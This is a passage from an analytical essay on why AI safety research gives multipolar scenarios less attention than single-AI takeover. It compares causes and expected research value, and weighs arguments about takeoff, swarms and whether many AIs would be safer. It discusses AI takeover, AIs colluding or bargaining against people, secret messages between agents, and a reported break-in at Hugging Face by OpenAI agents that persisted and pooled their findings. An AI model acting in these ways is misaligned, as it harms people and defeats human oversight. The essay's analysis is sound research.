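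The count of papers fits this explanation, but the description of the incentives is Delaney and colleagues' judgement. They deliberately left out the values of staff and managers, which may matter, since all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were also on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation at the time. The entry conditions of the 2026 call for multi-agent research also support the explanation somewhat, since they suggest the funders, including Google DeepMind, expected the market to leave some of this work undone.

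The same incentives also discourage research on the classic single-actor scenario. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling an AI that works against its makers and only one on model organisms of misalignment. Companies might not want publicity for methods that assume their own models have bad intentions, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its products may be easier to sue for negligence. Company incentives can therefore help explain why useful research crowds out other kinds, but they give little reason to expect more interest in one dominant AI than in many.

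### Cost and convenience

Testing a single model takes fewer runs than testing a population of models. With ten models and 100 tasks, a researcher needs 1,000 runs to test each model alone. Ten models can form 252 different groups of five, so testing every group on the same tasks takes 25,200 group runs. Each group run involves five models, so the total is 126,000 model runs, 126 times as many as testing each model alone. Testing only a sample of the groups would take fewer runs but might miss a combination that fails.

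Results for groups of models are also harder to score. A benchmark can compare one model's answers with a fixed list, but the result of a negotiation depends on the other side, and a model that cooperates with copies of itself may exploit a weaker model from another company. Academic careers reward work that avoids such problems. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research suits universities because it does not need the largest models and readily produces publishable papers.

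Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, however. Game theory needs little computing power, but Arb Research's review of 2025 lists only 12 papers in its theory agenda for aligning several AIs. The experts in O'Brien's survey rated progress on multi-agent measures and tests as quite achievable. Engineers who check AI agents before use devote a much larger share of their papers to multi-agent systems, which suggests that researchers find ways to test groups of agents when a product depends on it. The difficulty of running experiments also has no bearing on books and scenario documents, which can describe a superintelligence that has taken over the world without testing one.

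A survey asking researchers why they chose or abandoned particular projects could provide direct evidence. If most who gave up on multi-agent work cited lack of interest rather than cost or difficulty, convenience would look much less important.

### Funders and shared networks

If a few funders support a field and their advisers know one another, a small number of people can influence what many others study. AI safety has many such connections. Alexander Saeri, who led the largest of the expert surveys, commented on drafts of the multi-agent report by Reid and colleagues. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote their draft on how many superintelligences to expect during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

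Both of these connections supported work on multi-agent risks or on polarity itself, so a close network does not necessarily favour single-actor scenarios. Concentrated funding has also helped work on multipolar scenarios, since one Swiss donor provided most of the early money for cooperative AI.

Direct funding could explain only a small part of the low share of multi-agent papers. Open Philanthropy was credited in about 5% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Even if a tenth of those had been on multi-agent safety instead, the subject's share would have risen only from 1.9% to about 2.4%. Funders can have more influence through training courses, jobs and reading lists, which are not usually acknowledged in papers. Comparing papers by researchers inside and outside the established network could test for this. If both groups studied multi-agent safety equally often, the network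 would be an unlikely cause.

### Products and incidents

Researchers may have neglected multi-agent risks partly because there were few interacting agents to study, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues gave. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the subject would become more relevant to companies as their systems began to act on their own, although it might still be difficult to assign blame.

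The timing of later work supports these explanations. The MIT repository added a category for multi-agent risks by spring 2025, as companies were starting to sell agents. In 2026 the Australian government published Reid and colleagues' report, which it had funded as a follow-up to earlier work on multi-agent systems. The spread of agents also plausibly explains the $10 million call that Google DeepMind and its partners announced on 11 June 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot have prompted the call, because it happened about a month later.

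The availability of AI products explains less about which scenarios receive attention. Hanson and Bostrom were writing about worlds with many powers in 1998, when nobody could buy an AI agent. The agents in the 2026 intrusion all belonged to one company. New products may increase interest in how AIs interact without leading people to think more about who will hold power.

Yearly counts would be a better test. Safety papers of all kinds have multiplied since 2019, so a rise in the number of multi-agent papers would be weak evidence by itself. Multi-agent papers would have to make up a growing share of safety papers as agents spread. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether products or a cascade had caused the rise, because a cascade usually starts with a striking event. The cause would be easier to identify later, since interest that depends on incidents should fade when the incidents stop,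 while a cascade could continue without them.

### Sincere belief

People may write more about single-actor scenarios because they think them more likely. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both gave detailed reasons for taking such outcomes seriously. Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which invites readers to consider decentralised futures, accepts that most plausible scenarios for very capable AI arriving soon lean heavily towards one power. In the "positive" scenarios, AI laboratories work closely with the government or are nationalised, and in the "negative" ones, one AI escapes control. Someone who expects such AI within two to five years might therefore concentrate on these scenarios without being misled by vivid stories or other people's opinions.

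In the 2020 survey, specialists gave a takeover by one AI about the same median probability as a failure involving several. If researchers had divided their attention by likelihood alone, the two scenarios would have received roughly equal amounts. This suggests that beliefs about likelihood were not the main reason for the difference in attention, at least among specialists. Researchers may also have considered how much they could do about each scenario, which the survey did not cover.

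Researchers can focus on a single system without believing that there will be a single winner. One commenter on *Utopia in the Fog* expected a world full of superintelligent systems and did not think that one would probably dominate. The commenter still considered the usual arguments for alignment research valid, partly because competition makes the problem more urgent. Without competition, people could take their time before relying on new systems.

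Belief is also hard to separate from the other causes, because some of them work by changing what people believe. A vivid story can make a takeover seem more likely, and an informational cascade can spread that judgement. An expert who sincerely expects one AI to win may have reached that view by weighing arguments about takeoff, remembering a good story, or trusting colleagues. Researchers could test for this by interviewing the same people every year and recording their forecasts, their reasons and their choice of projects. If people usually changed projects after changing their forecasts, and could point to new evidence for the new forecasts, sincere belief would be the better explanation, though the belief could still be wrong.

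| Cause | What it could explain | State of the evidence | Hard to tell apart from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with one goal | Popularity of stories with a clear culprit | Analogy, from experiments on people, traffic simulations and simple films | Early influence, sincere belief |
| Early influence | Repetition of the same scenario | Analogy, from public scares about pollution and other risks | One agent with one goal, sincere belief, incidents |
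| Company incentives | Few company papers on multi-agent safety | Direct for the number of papers, inferred for the motives | Cost and convenience |
| Cost and convenience | Many studies of one model at a time | Direct for the extra runs needed, indirect for researchers' choices | Company incentives |
| Funders and shared networks | Similar priorities across organisations | Direct for the connections, little for their effect on topics | Early influence, sincere belief |
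| Products and incidents | Growing interest in interacting agents since 2025 | Direct for the timing, but without yearly shares | Early influence |
| Sincere belief | Scenarios that end with one power | Direct for what people said they expected, unclear for what they chose to study | One agent with one goal, early influence |

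## Whether multipolar scenarios deserve more attention

Explaining why a subject gets little attention does not show that it should get more. Researchers may overlook it out of habit, but they may also have looked for useful work on it and found none. Anyone who calls multipolar scenarios neglected needs a way to compare the value of one more project on them with the value of one more project on something else.

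The case for studying multipolar scenarios does not depend on whether a multipolar world would be safer for people. Someone who thinks such a world would be terrible has as much reason to study it as someone who hopes to bring it about.

### What extra work is worth

The value of extra work on a scenario depends on how likely the scenario is, how much is at stake in it, and how much the next unit of effort would change:

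value = p × s × r.

Here p is the probability of the scenario, s is the loss if it ends badly, and r is how much the next $10 million of research would lower the chance of a bad ending if the scenario happens. Past spending matters only through its effect on r. The first projects on a subject usually include the easiest ones, so r tends to be higher for subjects that have had little work, unless nobody knows what research to do.

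Suppose that a single-actor scenario has a probability of 60%, a multipolar scenario 30%, and neither 10%. A bad ending is a loss of 100 units in either scenario. These numbers and the values of r below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Scenario | p | s | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-actor | 0.6 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |
| Multipolar, if the research is fairly easy | 0.3 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
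| Multipolar, if the research is harder | 0.3 | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.009 |

The $10 million should go to the multipolar scenario if the research is fairly easy, even though that scenario is only half as likely, and to the single-actor scenario if the research is harder. The better choice changes when r crosses 0.0004, because a project on a scenario half as likely has to be twice as effective to have the same expected benefit.

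Nobody has measured r for either kind of scenario, and the available hints conflict. The experts in O'Brien's survey thought that progress on multi-agent topics was quite achievable. But the Cooperative AI Foundation turned down 99% of its applicants in 2024 while holding more than a year's spending in reserve, which suggests that good projects were scarce. Both hints concern multi-agent safety, which only partly overlaps with the question of who will hold power.

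### The arguments for more attention

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues that people favour single-actor scenarios partly because they consider them safer, yet have hardly examined the dangers of letting one organisation control advanced AI. It also argues that few people have described an attractive multipolar world in enough detail for others to judge it. It doesn't try to prove that a multipolar outcome is more likely or better. The institute funds work on multipolar scenarios, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

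The essay bears most directly on r where it lists technologies that could support such a world. One example is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Each component can reach only the parts of memory it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one component does not gain access to the rest. Mathematical proofs guarantee this isolation, and drones and other autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Another proposal is for AI agents that can read one another's code. In the dilemma of the two fishing firms, if A could read in B's code that B will hold back only as long as A does, A would lose by overfishing. Both are specific projects that a funder could pay for, though seL4 would be just as useful to a single dominant company.

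Another argument is that well-behaved agents do not necessarily make a well-behaved group. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer captains may obey the next warning.

If a fifth of the obedient captains decide after each warning to ignore the next one, the number turning back falls from 90 to 72, then 58, then 46. Starting with 95 obedient captains instead of 90 would leave 49 obeying the fourth warning, only about three more. A fine larger than the value of a catch would keep far more boats in harbour. Something similar could happen with AI agents even if no agent changed its behaviour, because customers could switch to the agents that earned them more.

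Bariach and Law want as much investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as in the agents themselves. They compare a world without such rules to the "state of nature" of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people live in constant strife because no common power restrains them. However, Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign everyone obeyed, which is close to a singleton. The essay also uses "singletons" for individual classes of AI systems, whereas Bostrom uses the word for a world order. The essay's argument is therefore mainly for multi-agent safety, and most of it would still apply if one government held all the power.

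The same is true of a more drastic proposal. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms. If he is right about the limit, a company running thousands of its own agents cannot rely on staff to supervise them, whether or not it has rivals.

### Whether a fast takeoff would leave one winner

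If the first superintelligence disabled all its rivals, plans for a lasting balance among many AIs would be useless. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's polarity model can quantify this objection. In the model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than its rival's lag and defence time combined, so it wins whenever either one alone is longer than the attack.

In one example, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, and gives a 92% probability that one of the two conditions holds. The remaining 8% of cases could end with or without a single winner, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. With odds of 92 to 8 and equal stakes, the next project on multipolar scenarios would have to be 11.5 times as effective as the next one on single-actor scenarios to be equally valuable.

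Other inputs reverse the result. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the modelled chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the inputs that favour one winner, partly because low spending on computer security favours the attacker. If each side can afford to find only one weakness in the defender's systems, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender that can afford to find and repair nearly every weakness is in a much better position. More AI projects would also shorten the lag.

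Wu answers four arguments for a single winner. The first is that an AI with a large enough lead would lack the doubts and internal disputes that might stop a human organisation from seizing power. The second is that an AI could grow without becoming inefficient, as large organisations do. The third is that it would keep its secrets better, and that rivals would need time to switch to its methods even if they learned them. The fourth is that a scientific breakthrough could be decisive, as European ships and guns were in the conquest of other continents.

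Wu accepts that each of these could happen but denies that any of them must happen. The reply to the fourth is the most convincing. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in 1945, and the United States did not gain control of the world even while it was the only country with the bomb. Rivals also had less to do than the leader, because building the means to resist domination usually takes less time than building the means to dominate. In the polarity model's terms, Wu is claiming that defence is faster than attack. That is plausible for states with nuclear weapons but much less certain for AIs that attack one another's software.

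Even someone confident that a single actor will win has reason to study the period before it does. Several companies or states would still be competing for the lead, and their rivalry could affect who won, how careful the winner was and whether a war broke out first. Research on verifying agreements between two AI programmes could be valuable in that period even if only one programme survived it. Research on a permanent balance of power would lose most of its value if one actor won.

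### How much capability a swarm adds

The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much a large number of AIs can achieve together. In the simplest account of self-improvement, AI takes over AI research and finds better algorithms, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the outcome may depend heavily on how well these researchers can work in parallel. If each has to wait for the others' results, a tenfold increase in their number may bring much less than a tenfold increase in progress.

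The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the limits are severe. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that more agents mostly add speed, because they can solve many problems at once. They help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger benefits from parallel agents than experiments have shown. His earlier work found that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He says the data are limited and the results could change.

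The philosopher Toby Ord reached a less reassuring conclusion from similar evidence. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found using ten times as many agents helps about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. In one case, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total to match a single agent, but each used half as many as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time. If the ratio held for much larger groups, using a million agents would help as much as giving one agent roughly 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens (3⁶ to 5⁶). Ord had hoped for a lower figure, because this one does not make an intelligence explosion less likely.

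Naam and Ord could both be right. Ord compares a swarm with one agent that gets more tokens, but a single agent also gets diminishing returns from extra tokens. A swarm could therefore achieve a respectable fraction of what one agent would with the same resources and still make only slow progress on the hardest problems.

Some news from 2026 counts against strong doubts. According to the introduction to Naam's post, many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, admits he had expected that people would have to organise groups of agents, at least for a while, as managers do with employees, but the AIs learned to organise the work themselves. However, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) points out that human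 groups produce collective stupidity as well as intelligence, so there is no reason to assume sociable AIs will produce only collective intelligence.

If swarms of AI agents are weak, the case for studying multipolar scenarios would be stronger in one way and weaker in another. A leading company with a million copies of its model would be less likely to leave its rivals behind, so a multipolar outcome would be more probable. But groups of ordinary agents would also be less dangerous, which would lower the stakes. This second effect may be small, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did their damage by persisting and sharing what they found, without needing a scientific breakthrough.

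*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* summarises a different challenge to the idea of one winner, an essay arguing that intelligence is social and that more powerful AI will therefore come from richer societies of people and agents, with no single giant mind at the centre. The evidence is that some models trained to reason well began producing what resembles a debate among several points of view, though they weren't designed to. But a debate inside one model still belongs to the model's owner, so the argument is more relevant to how AI will think than to how many powers there will be.

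### Whether aligning one system comes first

Some researchers would postpone the study of groups until developers can make one model behave as intended. A commenter in an online discussion about cooperation with AI supported this view with the example of the Hugging Face intrusion. The commenter argued that each agent in the swarm prioritized reaching its goal over obeying the law or avoiding damage, so the group only acted on priorities its members already had.

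The intrusion supports this argument only in part. Agents with better goals would presumably have stayed out of Hugging Face's network. But the agents pooled their discoveries, and some gave up their own chance of success for the group. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed either behavior. The argument is also weaker for conflicts between loyal agents, as in the fishing dilemma, where both agents do exactly what their owners want and the lake still loses its fish.

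Suppose research on groups has no value unless researchers first align single models, and there is a 50% chance that they do so in time. The value of the fairly easy multipolar research in the example above would then fall from 0.015 to 0.0075, below the 0.012 for single-actor research. But some work on groups would help even if the agents had bad goals. For instance, a method for detecting secret messages between agents is most useful when the agents cannot be trusted.

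A stronger reason to keep the present priorities is that work on single models can also make groups of them safer. Bariach and Law concede that training safe agents is essential and still unsolved, and they expect a world with more safe agents to be safer overall. If half of the risk reduction from single-actor research carried over to multipolar scenarios, the value of that research would rise by 0.3 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.003, to 0.015. The fairly easy multipolar research has the same value, so it would lose its advantage.

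Multipolar research can also help in single-actor scenarios. For example, methods for catching agents that collude would help a single company that uses one copy of its model to check another. If a tenth of the risk reduction from multipolar research carried over to the more likely single-actor scenario, it would gain 0.003 as well and be ahead again. The comparison therefore depends on which projects a funder is considering, and broad labels such as "multipolar" or "single-model" are a poor guide.

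*Plurality and 6pack.care* treats the two kinds of research as complements. "Vertical" alignment means making an AI do what people want, and "horizontal" alignment means preventing coordination failures. This division is sensible, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Whether many AIs would act as one

Even a world with many AIs might have only a few powerful actors. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* observes that the more computing power a developer needs to train a model, the more copies it can run with that computing power afterwards. There would therefore be many copies of the first very capable AI from the start. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, copies of one model should work together better than people do. Their weights are identical, so a developer can give all of them the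 same additional training, and each copy can understand what the others write.

A reader of that post doubted that the copies would stay so compatible. Training a model for one task slightly weakens it at many others, so a company could not train a million copies separately and then merge them into one model equally good at all million tasks. The reader also doubted that shared origins guarantee understanding, since programmers can be unable to follow code they wrote the night before.

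This objection applies most easily to copies of one model, but AIs from different makers could also strike a bargain, as the American and Chinese systems do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. If advanced AIs can make agreements with one another that people cannot join or check, having several of them may not protect anyone.

A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gave two reasons for hope. The first is that AIs of unrelated design are less likely to collude than copies of one AI, so people could trust a debate between them more. The second is that if two superintelligences of similar strength were in conflict, people might be too weak to defeat either but still strong enough to decide which one won. Each superintelligence would then have a reason to treat people well.

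*AI rights for human safety* offers a third reason. It proposes giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Many small, profitable exchanges between people and AIs would then give both sides something to lose by fighting, much as trade can discourage war between countries. This works only while people have something that AIs want and can't get more cheaply from one another. Otherwise, AIs would gain little from trading with people, and could respect contracts among themselves while ignoring those with humans.

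AIs might form an alliance against people, which makes a lasting balance of power less likely and so less worth studying. The same risk gives researchers more reason to study how AIs bargain, because people would have to detect or prevent such an alliance while the AIs were still separate.

### Whether a multipolar world would be safer

In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In the first, safety depends on trustworthy people building one superintelligence well. In the second, almost everyone has access to powerful AI and can use it for defence. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the plural world, but he thinks history gives reason to prefer it, because concentrated power led to some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He considers the danger of runaway AI largely hypothetical, and puts the burden of proof on those who would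 restrict AI to a few actors.

In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that broad access to AI would let the people who run websites and other systems find weaknesses before attackers do. He considers several companies with closed models much less risky than a monopoly, and thinks models that anyone can download would reduce the danger further. He adds that people could use each company's AI to check the others'.

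One reader replied to *Two AI futures to choose from* that having more models also creates more routes to disaster, and asked people to imagine a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is fair if one user with one model could kill millions of people, since no number of well-meaning users would make up for that harm. It is less fair for dangers that AI also helps people defend against.

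Naam's appeal to the burden of proof does not settle the matter either. No historical record can show what superintelligence would do, and strong evidence of an extinction risk might come too late to act on. The same difficulty applies to the risk of a dictatorship using AI to make itself permanent.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it could. They consider AIs that seek power for themselves and eventually become superintelligent, and they too tentatively conclude that many are safer than one. But the two arguments do not reinforce each other much, because Naam has in mind people who control many tools, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have in mind a world that AIs control.

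In their central thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

How much this helps depends on how many allies people need. Suppose that 20 AIs survive and that the values of each are independent of the rest:

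| Friendly AIs needed, out of 20 | Chance of having enough | Chance if competition halves each AI's odds to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 64% |
| 2 | 61% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |
| 4 | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.3% |

With the original odds, 20 AIs are safer than one if four friendly ones are enough, but less safe if people need five.

Bostrom, Critch and the story of *AI 2027* all suggest that competition makes developers less careful. The last column shows why this matters for the comparison. If competition halves each AI's chance of being friendly, and a single unhurried project would have kept the full 10%, then 20 AIs are safer only if people need no more than two allies. A single winner could also emerge from a race, and its chance of being friendly would then be lower too.

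The weakest assumption in the table is that the AIs turn out friendly or hostile independently of each other. If every company trains its AI with similar methods and data, all 20 may turn out the same way. If they always do, the chance of a good outcome is 10% however many AIs there are. Differences in how the AIs were made may therefore matter more for safety than their number.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see war as the main danger of the multipolar outcome. AIs might fight for a long time without a winner, and people could die as bystanders. A single AI poses its greatest risk once, at the start, while rival powers could go to war in any year. Suppose people need two allies and start with a 61% chance of a good outcome, but each year brings a 1% chance of a war that destroys humanity. The chance that people are still safe falls to about 22% after a century and about 10% after 180 years,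 the same as with one AI. Many generations would have lived in the meantime, so the choice depends partly on how much weight one gives to the distant future. It also depends on whether the powers could make peace more secure over time, which would lower the yearly risk below the constant 1% assumed here.

Wu compares the worst case with many AIs to the worst case with one, and prefers many. In both, the AIs first enslave people and later stop caring whether they live. A single ruling AI could exterminate humanity whenever it liked, but if there were several, a rival that expected to lose from the extermination might resist it. Human survival would then depend on the rival's self-interest, and on the AIs never reaching an agreement like the one in *AI 2027*.

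Whether a multipolar outcome is safer than a single AI matters most for policies that change how many powers there will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend measures that make a multipolar outcome more likely, and note that readers who think a single AI is safer should reverse each one. For example, helping a lagging project catch up would be a precaution if a multipolar outcome is safer, but a serious mistake if a single AI is. A study of how rival AIs might avoid war would be useful either way, as long as there is a reasonable chance that rivals will exist.
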